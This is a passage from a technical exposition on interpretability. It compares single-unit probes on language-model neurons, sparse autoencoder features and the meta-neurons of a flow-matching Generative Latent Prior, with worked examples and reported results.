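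In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) made this comparison on a billion-parameter language model from EleutherAI's Pythia series. They tested neurons in four early layers for two-word phrases such as "social security". They then repeated the test after multiplying the neurons' activations by random matrices, which turned each unit into an arbitrary mixture of neurons. The best neurons identified the phrases better than the best mixtures did. This supports the earlier argument that MLP neurons are more natural units than arbitrary directions.

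### Finding the unit

One layer of the largest Pythia model that Gurnee and colleagues studied has 16,384 neurons, so they needed a quick way to find the promising ones. The procedure in current use builds on theirs:

1. On the training set, compute each unit's mean over the positive examples and its mean over the negative ones, and rank the units by the size of the gap.
2. Keep the units at the top of the ranking and fit a logistic regression to each.
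3. Choose the unit with the best AUC on the validation set.
4. Report that unit's AUC on the test set.

Gurnee and colleagues ranked the units, fitted a classifier to the top one and reported its F1 on held-out data. Luo and colleagues added the validation step and kept 512 candidates for their main comparison.

Keeping several candidates helps because the gap between means depends on a unit's scale. A unit with a gap of 1 and a standard deviation of 10 ranks above a unit with a gap of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 when units are ranked by gap. But if both are Gaussian, the first has an AUC of 0.53 and the second has an AUC of almost 1.

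This seems to have caused little trouble for MLP neurons. Gurnee and colleagues compared several rankings in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They tested more than 100 yes-or-no properties, such as those about a text's language, a word's part of speech or an athlete's sport. The neuron with the largest gap had an average F1 of 0.832. A ranking that allows for each neuron's variance also gave 0.832, and a search with optimality guarantees gave 0.831 and took about 180 times as long. Neurons picked at random averaged 0.573. With eight neurons instead of one, the best method reached 0.906. All these figures are somewhat inflated because they come from whichever layer did best on the held-out data.

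### What the chosen neurons respond to

Some of the neurons found this way come close to standing for one concept. In the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that were active almost only in French text, or almost only in Go code. Fixing one French neuron at zero in the 70-million-parameter model raised its prediction loss on French text by 8% on average and barely changed its loss on other languages, so the model both concentrated information about French in that neuron and used it. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, removing one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. There was even less sign that the model used individual neurons that tracked facts about people, such as their occupation, because removing them one at a time had very little effect on its ability to classify people by those facts.

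A high score can also come from a neuron that responds to many other things. For two-word phrases, the negative examples contained only one of the two words, as in "social" followed by something other than "security". Many neurons in early layers separated the phrase from these examples almost perfectly. In a much larger body of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. Summing the activations of three of these neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination that Gurnee and colleagues observed, because the three shared few other triggers. They concluded that early layers store more phrases than they have neurons by giving each phrase its own combination of neurons, which is usually called superposition.

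The test for athletes had a similar problem. It found separate neurons for the names of baseball players, basketball players and so on. When Gurnee and colleagues computed each neuron's average activation on each word in the vocabulary, most of these neurons responded to words about the sport in general, and the ice hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada. Another neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings, which are so rare in ordinary text that they barely affected the score.

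Low scores are ambiguous too. A network might have no neuron for "athlete" but a good one for each sport, so any one neuron would miss most athletes. Larger models may also split a concept that a smaller one treats as a whole. For example, Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a larger model could divide words in capitals into abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. The best single neuron would then score lower even though the model makes finer distinctions. In their experiments, concentration increased with model size on average but hardly changed for parts of speech and two-word phrases.

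Gurnee and colleagues found no single neuron that detected false statements well. A probe that combined neurons improved as it used more of them, up to about 1,024, where it reached 90% accuracy. They suspect that even this probe was detecting unexpected wording rather than falsehood.

### Between one unit and all of them

Testing larger groups of units shows how widely a concept is spread. In the 16-coordinate example, the AUC is 0.76 for one coordinate, 0.84 for two, 0.92 for four and 0.98 for eight. Measuring this in a real network takes a lot of computation, because the best group of each size is unknown and each candidate group normally needs its own probe. Even a greedy search, which adds one coordinate at a time and never removes any, would require training 37,175 probes to choose 50 coordinates out of 768.

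In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) used a generative probe that does not need retraining for each subset of coordinates. For each value of a label, such as past or present tense, they fitted one Gaussian to the activations with that value, which gave a mean vector and a covariance matrix. The distribution of any subset of coordinates is then a Gaussian with only the matching entries of the mean and covariance, so they could fit the model once and score any subset by Bayes' rule. Because each value has its own covariance matrix, the probe can also use differences in spread, unlike a linear probe.

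They applied it to grammatical properties in 36 languages and two kinds of word vector: fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector, and BERT, a language model whose vectors depend on the sentence. About 10 coordinates of fastText were enough for most properties, compared with about 35 of BERT's 768. Two coordinates of fastText gave about twice as much information about the labels as two of BERT, but most of that gap had closed by 50 coordinates.

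The method's weakness is that real activations are not exactly Gaussian. Adding a coordinate sometimes lowered the estimate of information, though it can't lower the true amount. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore reported the best estimate for any smaller group they had already tried. In *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022), Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues replaced the Gaussians with a linear classifier. During training they repeatedly drew a random subset of coordinates and set the rest to zero, so that one set of weights would work for any subset. Across 29 combinations of language and grammatical property, the classifier generally recovered more information than the Gaussian probe.

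The Gaussian probe differs from a generative prior in Luo and colleagues' sense, although both are generative. The probe learns how activations are distributed given each label, so every new concept needs new labelled data and a new model. A generative prior is trained without labels, and the same model works for every concept. With the Gaussian probe, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues select among the network's existing coordinates, whereas a trained prior has internal units of its own.

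### The 113 tasks

A sparse autoencoder also supplies new units, and Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether these make concepts easier to detect. Their 113 yes-or-no tasks vary widely in difficulty. Some involve detecting the phrase "living room" in a text or identifying the programming language of a piece of code. Others involve judging whether a headline made the front page, whether one sentence follows logically from another, or whether an answer to a science question is correct. Inputs run from 5 to 1,024 tokens, and the average test set has 1,945 examples.

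The main experiments used the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues ranked SAE features by the gap between class means, kept the top 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression to those. They compared the results with five methods that use the activation itself:

- logistic regression on all coordinates;
- logistic regression after reducing the activation to its main directions of variation;
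- nearest neighbours, which classifies an example by the most similar training examples;
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees;
- a small neural network.

Kantamneni and colleagues simulated someone who must choose a probing method before seeing the test data. For each task, they picked the ordinary method with the best validation AUC and recorded its test AUC. They then added the SAE probes to the options and repeated the process. If SAE features were useful, the second test AUC should have been higher. They selected methods on validation data because comparing the best SAE probe with the best ordinary probe on each test set would have favored whichever side had more attempts.

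With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. SAE probes also did worse in a direct comparison of test scores, so luck in the selection doesn't explain the result. Such luck can lower the average because each extra method adds another chance that one scores best on the validation data by luck.

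### Harder conditions

SAE features would be more likely to help where ordinary probes struggle. With few examples, for instance, a probe restricted to meaningful features might overfit less. Kantamneni and colleagues reduced the training set in steps from 1,024 examples to 2, and separately varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. Adding SAE probes to the collection produced no meaningful average gain in either case, although the procedure chose them for as many as 40 tasks. They also flipped up to half of the training labels. Because wrong labels make the validation data unreliable too, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression in this test, and the SAE probe did worse on average.

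In the last condition, the test examples for eight tasks differed in kind from the training examples, for instance because they were in another language or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. SAE probes often performed worse than logistic regression on these examples. The "living room" task shows why. One SAE feature tracked the English words rather than the room, so its AUC was 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after translation into French. None of the phrase's translations into 15 languages activated the feature as strongly as the English original, and the French one did not activate it at all.

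Single features could also score well by tracking irrelevant differences between the two sets of examples. One feature had an AUC of about 0.99 on three different tasks about the topic of a news story, apparently because it tracked the length of the text. Another, described as "strings of numbers, often with mathematical notations", identified headlines from the Obama years with an AUC of 0.78.

A single unit did have one advantage over larger probes, which is that it was less affected by wrong labels. A standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences contains many labelling errors. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of a sample of 1,000 labels. Judged by that vote, one SAE feature that responds to ungrammatical text was about as accurate as logistic regression overall and much more accurate on the mislabelled sentences. It therefore did worse on the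 correctly labelled ones. The advantage makes sense, because a probe with thousands of weights can learn the labelling errors, while a 1-D probe has very few parameters to fit them with. Logistic regression also helped reveal the errors, since many of the sentences labelled grammatical that it confidently called ungrammatical were indeed ungrammatical.

### Looking beyond the last token

These experiments used only the last token, and a concept may be clearer elsewhere in the text. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that took each feature's highest value over all tokens. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their tasks, the share on which SAE probes beat ordinary probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then gave the ordinary probes a comparable improvement, a learned weighting of the tokens, and the share fell to 8.7%. More than half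 of the apparent advantage had come from comparing improved SAE probes with ordinary probes that still used only one token.

The choice of token matters for ordinary concept directions too. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) projected the activations of an 11-billion-parameter Llama model onto directions for labelled concepts. For emotions in text, using the last token gave an F1 of 0.21, while using only tokens with extremely high scores gave 0.45. A poor last-token result may therefore mean that the network represents the concept earlier in the text.

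### Single units since then

Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight upward trend in probing scores that was not statistically significant. The test has become a standard way to compare SAEs. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of such tests, includes 35 yes-or-no tasks with 4,000 training examples each. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses probes with 1, 20 and 100 features to compare two ways of training SAEs. It selects the features again within every fold of cross-validation, so that the examples used to check a setting don't influence which features the probe gets.

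Kantamneni and colleagues gave the SAE probe 16 or 128 features in most of their comparisons. On almost every task, the AUC rose as they added features, which suggests that one feature seldom contained all the useful information in the SAE's features. Luo and colleagues ran the 113 tasks on two Llama models with one unit at a time, again using the last token. The table gives the average test AUC of the best unit of each kind.

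| Host model | SAE feature | Coordinate of the layer's output | MLP neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

The MLP neurons did best of the three in both models, although they weren't trained to match human concepts. The layer's output belongs to the residual stream, whose axes are arbitrary, yet its best coordinates averaged 0.77. This may be because, as in the 16-coordinate example, a concept spread over many coordinates is spread unevenly, so some carry more of it than others. With thousands of coordinates to choose from, some may also score well by chance.

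SAE features may score low partly because of how AUC treats zeros. Suppose a feature is active on 60% of baseball passages and on no others. It gives the remaining 40% the same score of zero as the negatives, and ties count half, so its AUC is 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8. A neuron that is never exactly zero can still rank those remaining passages against the negatives. Even so, the figures are no evidence that these SAEs represented the 113 concepts in single units better than the host models' own neurons did. The units of Luo and colleagues' generative model, trained on the same kind of data as an SAE, scored higher than all three.

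## Learning the distribution of activations

The units that outscored Llama's own neurons are part of Luo and colleagues' generative prior. A generative prior models the probability density p(h) of a host model's activations h. This density is high for activations the host model often produces and close to zero for those it never produces.

The prior here is p(h), the distribution of the activation itself. The earlier formula for the log-odds used a different kind of prior, the shares π₁ and π₀, which gave the probability that a passage was about baseball before anyone looked at it. p(h) is useful when we have only a damaged version z of an activation and want the original. By Bayes' rule, p(h | z) is proportional to p(z | h) · p(h), so a good guess must both fit z and be common in the host model.

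The density p(h) is a sum, π₁p(h | baseball) + π₀p(h | other sports), and unlabelled activations don't show the two terms separately. If the two groups are equally common and Gaussian, with means two standard deviations apart, a linear probe has an AUC of 0.92, but the sum has a single peak, with no gap between the groups.

### From one Gaussian to thousands

The simplest model of p(h) is one Gaussian, which needs only a mean and a covariance matrix Σ. Estimating Σ is easy because unlabelled activations are plentiful. Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises Σ by the directions along which activations vary most. Standard PCA doesn't define a density, but probabilistic PCA does. All of these methods use only means and covariances. In the earlier four-point example, with points at (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The fitted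 Gaussian is therefore round and densest at the centre, where there are no data.

Sparse coding, the method behind SAEs, assumes that each activation is a weighted sum of a few dictionary directions. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show in *Projecting Assumptions* that an SAE's encoder adds further assumptions. In the common ReLU and JumpReLU designs, each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates the concept from everything else. The TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of features per activation, can separate concepts by angle but assumes that they all occupy the same number of dimensions. In experiments ranging from toy data to real activations, the SAEs missed concepts that broke these assumptions. In the four-point example, a ReLU feature can respond to one of the two positive points but not both, which limits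 its AUC to 0.75. An SAE also models the distribution incompletely, because it rebuilds activations from features but doesn't specify how often each combination of features occurs.

A mixture of many Gaussians still gives an explicit formula for p(h), but it doesn't use a single global dictionary. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (*From Directions to Regions*, 2026) fitted mixtures of about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 Gaussians to activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, using 100 million activations for each mixture. Each Gaussian covers one region of activation space and has its own centre and ten directions of variation.

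For any activation, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it came from region k, called the region's responsibility. This is a single number learned without labels, so it could serve as a concept score. Because the regions have different covariances, the log ratio of two regions' responsibilities contains squared terms, which a linear probe lacks.

Some regions found by Shafran and colleagues covered broad themes, such as films, while others covered a single word, such as "National". Emotions took up several neighbouring regions, so a region need not match a concept. The same problem arises in the four-point example, where four narrow Gaussians fit the data perfectly, but the concept covers two of them, so the responsibility of any one has an AUC of at most 0.75. The experimenter also has to choose the number of regions, and larger mixtures had a greater share of narrow regions.

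### Flow matching

A diffusion model has no formula for p(h) with a fixed shape. It learns the distribution by learning to remove noise from samples. Luo and colleagues use a version called flow matching, in which each training step works as follows:

1. Take a real activation and standardise it by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Call the result z₀.
2. Draw a vector ε of independent standard normal noise, and a noise level t between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.
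3. Mix the two: z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tε.
4. Feed z_t and t to the network, which outputs a prediction û of the velocity u = ε − z₀.
5. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the squared error ‖û − u‖².

The velocity is the rate at which z_t changes as t increases. The network can't determine it exactly, because many combinations of activation and noise give the same z_t. *SoFlow* (2025) explains that the best velocity field is the expected velocity given z_t.

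This average contains a guess at the clean activation. Rearranging the formula for z_t gives ε − z₀ = (z_t − z₀)/t, so the best prediction of the velocity is

(z_t − E[z₀ | z_t]) / t,

where E[z₀ | z_t] is the average of all clean activations that could have produced z_t, weighted by their probability. A network that predicts velocities well must therefore be able to work out this average, which depends on p(h).

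To generate a new activation, we start from pure noise z₁ and lower t in steps. Each step from t to a smaller value t′ applies the update

z_t′ = z_t + û · (t′ − t).

At t = 0 we undo the standardisation and have a sample.

### Two groups on a line

A one-dimensional example shows why removing noise can require recognising a group. Suppose clean values are either m or −m, each half the time. Given the group, the noisy value z_t is normal with mean (1 − t)m or −(1 − t)m and standard deviation t. Dividing the two densities gives the odds that z_t came from the positive group:

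exp(2(1 − t)m · z_t / t²).

The probability P of the positive group is therefore

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(1 − t)m · z_t / t²)).

The best guess of the clean value weights m by P and −m by 1 − P, which gives

E[z₀ | z_t] = m(2P − 1) = m · tanh((1 − t)m · z_t / t²).

The formula for P is that of a 1-D logistic regression probe with weight w = 2(1 − t)m/t² and bias b = 0. Training uses no labels, but the network still has to compute P, or something equivalent, because the best correction for the noise depends on which group the value came from.

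With m = 1 and t = 0.5, a noisy value of 0.5 gives P = 0.88 and a guess of 0.76. At t = 0.9, the same value gives P = 0.53 and a guess of 0.06, because the noise mostly hides which group the value came from. At t = 0.1, the group is clear from almost every noisy value, so the guess is nearly always very close to 1 or −1.

This recognition lowers the loss. For m = 1, a denoiser that uses only the mean and variance of the data can reach an average loss of π/2, or about 1.57, while the denoiser with the tanh reaches about 1.02.

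The quality of generated samples depends on the number of steps. Starting from z₁ = 0.3, one step to t = 0 gives 0, which is the mean of the data but never occurs in them. Two equal steps give 0.29, and four give 0.997. With real activations, samples that Luo and colleagues generated in few steps also missed part of the distribution, but about 20 steps were enough to match it on a plot of its two main directions.

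### Limits of the example

The result extends to many dimensions. Aranguri and Insulla (2024), in *Phase-aware Training Schedule Simplifies Learning in Flow-Based Generative Models*, study two Gaussian clouds centred at μ and −μ, with standard deviation s in every direction and a share p of the data in the positive cloud. In the notation used here, with v = t² + (1 − t)²s², the best guess of the clean vector is

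((1 − t)s²/v) · z_t + (t²/v) · μ · tanh((1 − t)(μ · z_t)/v + b),

where b = ½ log(p/(1 − p)). The first term shrinks the noisy vector towards zero. The second contains the projection onto μ, which is also the best linear probe for telling these clouds apart.

Aranguri and Insulla then analysed a small network with a single tanh unit, trained on this task. In the limit of many dimensions and unlimited data, the unit's weights line up with μ at the high noise levels where the group is still uncertain, so training without labels produces a detector for the group. The derivation is heuristic, and the network was easy to interpret because they based its architecture on the exact formula. A deep network could compute the same function using many units, each computing part of it.

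A denoiser can learn the distribution of activations without learning to detect some concepts. In the four-point example, all four points are equally common, so the sign of one coordinate doesn't help predict the other. The best denoiser therefore applies a tanh to each coordinate separately and doesn't need to compute whether the signs agree, which is the concept. The unlabelled data contain four groups, and labels are needed to tell which two belong together.

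A denoiser may also fail to learn a concept that explains little of the variance. Standardised Llama activations with 4,096 coordinates have a total variance of 4,096. A concept that is present in half of the tokens and moves the mean by 2 along one direction contributes 1 to that total. If it is present in only 1% of tokens, it contributes 0.04. A network with limited capacity can reduce its loss more by learning other things.

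Image models provide some evidence that denoising produces meaningful units. *Unconditional CNN denoisers contain sparse semantic representation of images* (2025) examines networks trained only to remove noise from pictures. Averaging each channel of the middle block over the picture gave a sparse vector, and pictures with similar vectors looked alike. Clustering the vectors grouped pictures that were related in meaning, but the groups only partially matched the objects in the pictures. This suggests that a denoiser can learn recognisable categories without labels, though not necessarily the ones people would choose.

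### The Generative Latent Prior

Luo and colleagues call their diffusion model of activations a Generative Latent Prior, or GLP. It is a stack of MLP blocks of the kind that Llama itself uses, known as SwiGLU blocks. If x is the vector entering a block, hidden unit i computes

SiLU(wᵢ · x) · (vᵢ · x),

where wᵢ and vᵢ are learned directions and SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and sends large negative ones nearly to zero. A matrix turns the hidden units back into a vector of the original size, and the block adds this vector to x. The noise level enters by rescaling wᵢ · x before the SiLU. These hidden units are the meta-neurons that Luo and colleagues later test for concepts.

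The GLP processes each token's activation separately, so it needs no attention. Its internal vector is twice as long as the activation, and each block's hidden layer is twice as wide as that vector, with 16,384 units for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Luo and colleagues found in early experiments that a GLP had to be wide relative to the activations to generate good samples.

The training data were one billion activations from Llama's middle layer, collected as it processed web pages from the FineWeb collection. They came from every token position except the marker at the start of each document. Each GLP trained on each activation once, in batches of 4,096. The longest run took 5.6 days on one GPU.

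The four GLPs trained for the 1-billion-parameter Llama have 3, 6, 12 and 24 blocks, and 0.5, 0.9, 1.7 and 3.3 billion parameters respectively. The largest is bigger than that Llama itself. The one GLP trained for the 8-billion-parameter Llama has 6 blocks and 3.4 billion parameters.

### Checking the samples

Nobody can judge a generated activation by looking at it, so Luo and colleagues compared 50,000 generated activations with 50,000 real ones using the Fréchet distance. This metric fits a Gaussian to each set and measures how far apart the two Gaussians are, so lower is better. Two sets of real activations also differ slightly by chance, so the distance between them is a realistic lower limit. The table also shows the distance for an SAE's reconstructions of real activations, which are easier to produce than activations generated from noise.

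| Host model | Real activations | SAE | GLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 0.22 | 1.99 | 0.53 (24 blocks) |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 2.60 | 6.91 | 5.93 (6 blocks) |

For the smaller host, even the 3-block GLP scored 0.68, much better than the SAE. The GLP's advantage was much smaller for the larger host, where its distance was 2.3 times the lower limit and the SAE's was 2.7 times. The GLPs also had several times as many parameters as the SAEs.

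The Fréchet distance depends only on means and covariances. Samples from a single Gaussian with the right mean and covariance would therefore come close to the lower limit, even though a Gaussian has none of the structure that a GLP is supposed to find. A good GLP must have a low Fréchet distance, but a low distance can't show that the GLP has learned more than a Gaussian. The plot of the two main directions is even weaker evidence, because the SAE's reconstructions also looked like real activations in that plot.

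A more demanding check is to put altered activations back into Llama and measure how much worse it predicts text. Luo and colleagues mixed each activation with noise up to t = 0.5, used the GLP to remove the noise in 20 steps, and inserted the result. This raised the loss of the 8-billion-parameter Llama by 0.051, while inserting the SAE's reconstructions raised it by 0.198. In the version of Llama trained to follow instructions, whose activations were not used to train either method, the increases were 0.086 for the GLP and 0.222 for the SAE.

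This shows that the GLP restores details that matter to the host model. The comparison with the SAE is harder to interpret because the two methods discard different amounts of information. At t = 0.5, the noisy activation still contains much of the original. At a noise level near zero, the GLP would return the activation almost unchanged and the loss would hardly rise. Luo and colleagues suggest that the SAE does worse because it trades accuracy for sparsity, which makes its reconstructions less like real activations.

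### How the loss falls with compute

Larger GLPs trained on more activations had lower loss. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama, Luo and colleagues fitted the curve

L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1 · C^(−0.169),

where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of activations. The constant 0.52 is the estimated loss with unlimited compute. It isn't zero, because even a perfect model can't recover the exact noise. Halving the distance to this limit takes about 60 times as much compute. The largest run used about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, for which the curve gives a loss of 0.76. Performance in probing and steering improved along with the loss.

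A network that always predicted a velocity of zero would have a loss of 2, because the noise and the standardised activation each contribute a variance of 1. A model that treated the coordinates as independent Gaussians would reach a loss of π/2, as in the one-dimensional example. A Gaussian model that included the covariances would reach π/2 times the average standard deviation along the principal axes, which is less than π/2 when the variances along those axes are unequal. For example, if a tenth of the axes had nine-tenths of the variance, with the variance spread evenly within each group, the loss would be 0.94.

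For any distribution, this formula also gives the lowest loss that a linear denoiser can reach. The gap between that loss and a GLP's lower loss therefore measures what the GLP has learned beyond means and covariances. Luo and colleagues don't report this comparison, so it is unclear how much of the drop from 2 to 0.76 a single Gaussian could have achieved.

In *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, Hinjos and Urcelay (2026) repeated the experiment on ESM-2, a family of models trained on protein sequences instead of text. For the version with 8 million parameters, they trained GLPs of four depths on 100 million and 500 million activations. The losses of all eight GLPs lay roughly on one curve when plotted against compute, but its exponent was only 0.056, compared with 0.169 for Llama.

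Much of this difference may come from how Hinjos and Urcelay fitted their curve. They considered their range of compute too short to estimate the limiting loss and treat the fit as descriptive. Their loss fell from 1.017 to 0.835 as compute rose 36-fold, which matches a power law with a limit of zero. If we ignore the limit for Llama too, the curve of Luo and colleagues has an average slope of about 0.10 over the same range. The loss on protein activations would still fall more slowly, but by a factor of less than two instead of three. The protein GLPs' lower loss at equal compute doesn't mean they are better, since the loss also depends on how unequal the variances are.

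The protein results also show that a GLP with a lower loss can produce worse samples. A GLP with 24 blocks, trained on 100 million activations, had a loss of 0.924 and a Fréchet distance 4.1 times the lower limit. One with 3 blocks, trained on 500 million activations, had a higher loss, 0.946, but a distance only 3.3 times the limit. With 24 blocks and 500 million activations, the ratio fell to 2.4, about the same as for the best Llama GLPs.

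### What the method still assumes

Luo and colleagues write that a GLP "imposes no structural assumptions", and their project page adds that it places no constraints on the architecture. They are contrasting it with PCA and SAEs, and in that sense the claim is fair, because flow matching doesn't require concepts to be directions or activations to be sparse. Given unlimited data and a large enough network, a GLP could in principle learn any ordinary distribution, whereas a single Gaussian could not. In practice, though, a GLP depends on many other choices.

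The GLP models single tokens from a single layer, and Luo and colleagues list both as limitations. It has no access to the activations of neighbouring tokens, so it can't learn how activations at different positions vary together. Luo and colleagues also trained a GLP on all 16 layers of the smaller Llama, with each activation's layer as an input. Its samples for the middle layer had a Fréchet distance of 0.66, compared with 0.55 for a GLP trained only on that layer. *UniSteer* (2026) gives its flow-matching model the token's position and a text description as well as the layer.

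The training corpus determines which activations count as typical. A GLP trained on web pages learns p(h) for web pages, so activations that are common in, say, legal contracts may get a low density. Hinjos and Urcelay saw such an effect with proteins. They added noise to protein activations, removed it with a GLP, and let ESM-2 rewrite parts of the sequence, without steering towards any property. Both hydrophobic and hydrophilic proteins became more hydrophobic, whereas rewriting without the GLP moved both groups towards intermediate hydrophobicity.

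Standardisation is also a choice. Dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation makes the result depend on the coordinate axes, even though the residual stream has no favoured axes. Rotating the activations first would generally produce a different standardised distribution, and so a different training problem.

Gaussian noise is equally strong in every direction, so it first hides the directions along which activations vary little. If the standard deviation along a direction is s, signal and noise are equally strong at t = s/(1 + s). For s = 0.1, this happens at t of about 0.09, and by t = 0.5 the noise is ten times as strong as the signal. A concept that depends on such a direction can affect the best guess only when t is small.

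Drawing t uniformly also favours some concepts over others. Aranguri and Insulla consider two groups whose means differ in every coordinate. In d dimensions, a sample's group is determined during generation when the data make up about 1/√d of the mix. With 4,096 coordinates this is 1/64, so less than 2% of training steps use noise levels that high. They propose more training at the levels that matter for a given feature, and preliminary experiments on handwritten digits supported this. The right levels may be hard to guess in advance. *Feature Information Dynamics in Diffusion* (2026) reports that the order in which an image model determines an object's category and outline depends on how the images are represented.

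The choice of architecture matters most for anyone who wants to read concepts from single units. The flow matching loss depends on the predicted velocity, not on how the network computes it, so two networks that predict the same velocity get the same loss even if one detects baseball with a single hidden unit and the other with fifty. Any concentration of a concept in a few units must come from the SwiGLU blocks, their width and the training process. Hindupur and colleagues draw a similar lesson from earlier theory, which found that a model can learn separate factors only if its built-in biases match the structure of the data. A GLP makes weaker assumptions than an SAE about how activations are distributed, but none of its units is guaranteed to match a concept.

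## Reading a concept from one unit of the prior

The units of a trained GLP, called meta-neurons, are unlabeled. To find out whether any of them tracks a given concept, Luo and colleagues fit a 1-D probe to each one, as with any other set of units. The only new step is running the activation through the GLP to get each meta-neuron's value.

### The test, step by step

A GLP works with activations from one layer only. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Llama Frechet Distance Reference Activations*, a set of sample activations for checking GLPs, give this as layer 7 for the 1-billion-parameter Llama and layer 15 for the 8-billion one. The test for one concept then goes as follows:

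1. Run each labelled text through Llama and keep the last token's activation at that layer.
2. Standardise the activation with the means and standard deviations used in training the GLP. Call the result z₀.
3. Draw a noise vector ε and form z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tε at a fixed noise level t. The main comparison uses t = 0.1.
4. Run the GLP once on z_t and t, and record SiLU(wᵢ · x) · (vᵢ · x) for every hidden unit i in every block, where x is the vector entering that block.
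5. Choose one unit in the same way as for neurons: shortlist the 512 with the largest gap between class means, take the one with the best validation AUC, and report its test AUC.

The GLP generates nothing here. Its predicted velocity, the only output it learned to produce, goes unused.

The GLP for the larger Llama has 6 blocks with 16,384 hidden units each, or 98,304 candidate meta-neurons. The GLP for the smaller Llama has 24 blocks with 8,192 each, or 196,608. A shortlist of 512 could miss the best one, especially since ranking by the gap between means favours units with large values. Luo and colleagues checked the shortlist on Llama's own units by probing all of them instead, and the average AUCs were the same to two decimal places. That check covered at most 14,336 units per model and no meta-neurons. If the shortlist misses good meta-neurons, the published GLP scores are too low.

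### Why add noise, and what it does to the score

Luo and colleagues add noise to an activation before looking for information in it, so that the GLP receives the kind of input it saw in training. At t = 0.1, a standardised coordinate of z_t has a variance of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so a clean activation presented as if it had that noise level would be about 10% too long. At t = 0.5, it would be 41% too long.

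Presenting the clean activation with t = 0, its true noise level, would make the GLP's task trivial. The velocity is ε − z₀, and at t = 0 the input is exactly z₀ and contains no information about ε. Since ε averages zero, the best prediction is −z₀, which a network can produce by flipping signs. At t = 1 the input is pure noise, and the best prediction is the input itself. The GLP has to use what it has learned about activations only at noise levels between these two.

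The same passage gets a different score with each draw of the noise ε. How much this lowers the AUC depends on the within-class standard deviation along the direction carrying the concept. Suppose the concept shifts the projection onto that direction by two of these standard deviations, so that a linear score on clean activations has an AUC of 0.92. If the standard deviation is 1 in standardised units, fresh noise for each example leaves the AUC at 0.92 for t = 0.1 and lowers it to 0.84 for t = 0.5. If the standard deviation is only 0.1, the AUC falls to 0.83 at t = 0.1 and to 0.56 at t = 0.5.

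An experimenter can reduce this loss by running the GLP several times with different noise and averaging each unit's values. With a standard deviation of 1 and t = 0.5, averaging 16 draws would raise the linear score from 0.84 to about 0.915, but would take 16 times as much compute.

Another option is to use the same noise vector for every example. For a linear score this removes the problem, because the noise adds the same constant to every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. A meta-neuron isn't linear, so a shared noise vector moves all the activations to a different part of its curve, where it may separate them better or worse. Luo and colleagues read the units from a single pass, which rules out averaging, but they don't specify whether examples share a noise vector. At t = 0.1 the choice probably has little effect on an average over 113 tasks. It could still change which unit scores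 highest on a particular task, so anyone reusing a published unit should check that it keeps its score under new noise.

### One axis, and a curved boundary

A meta-neuron is one coordinate of a hidden layer, so within the GLP the score is a projection onto a single axis. The final classifier is as simple as it was for Llama's own neurons, since it can only keep or reverse the order of the values. The encoder, the function that turns an activation into the unit's value, is different. It usually doesn't correspond to a fixed direction in Llama's activation space.

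A unit in the GLP's first block is the easiest to analyse. Write a for wᵢ · x and b for vᵢ · x. Leaving out rescaling, each of these is a projection of the noisy activation onto some direction, possibly plus a constant. The unit multiplies b by SiLU(a), where

SiLU(a) = a / (1 + e^(−a)).

The unit equals 1 wherever b = 1/SiLU(a), for example at b = 3.21 for a = 0.5, 1.37 for a = 1, 0.57 for a = 2 and 0.25 for a = 4. These points lie on a curve, so a threshold on the unit's value gives a curved boundary between "present" and "absent", whereas a threshold on a linear score would give a straight one.

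The four-point example from earlier, in which the concept is present when two coordinates have the same sign, shows what this curvature makes possible. No direction does better than chance on it. Let a and b be the two coordinates:

| a | b | Concept present? | SiLU(a) | SiLU(a) · b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| −1 | −1 | yes | −0.269 | 0.269 |
| 1 | −1 | no | 0.731 | −0.731 |
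| −1 | 1 | no | −0.269 | −0.269 |

Both positives score above zero and both negatives below it, so this single unit has an AUC of 1. This is because SiLU(a) always has the same sign as a, so the product is positive exactly when the two signs agree.

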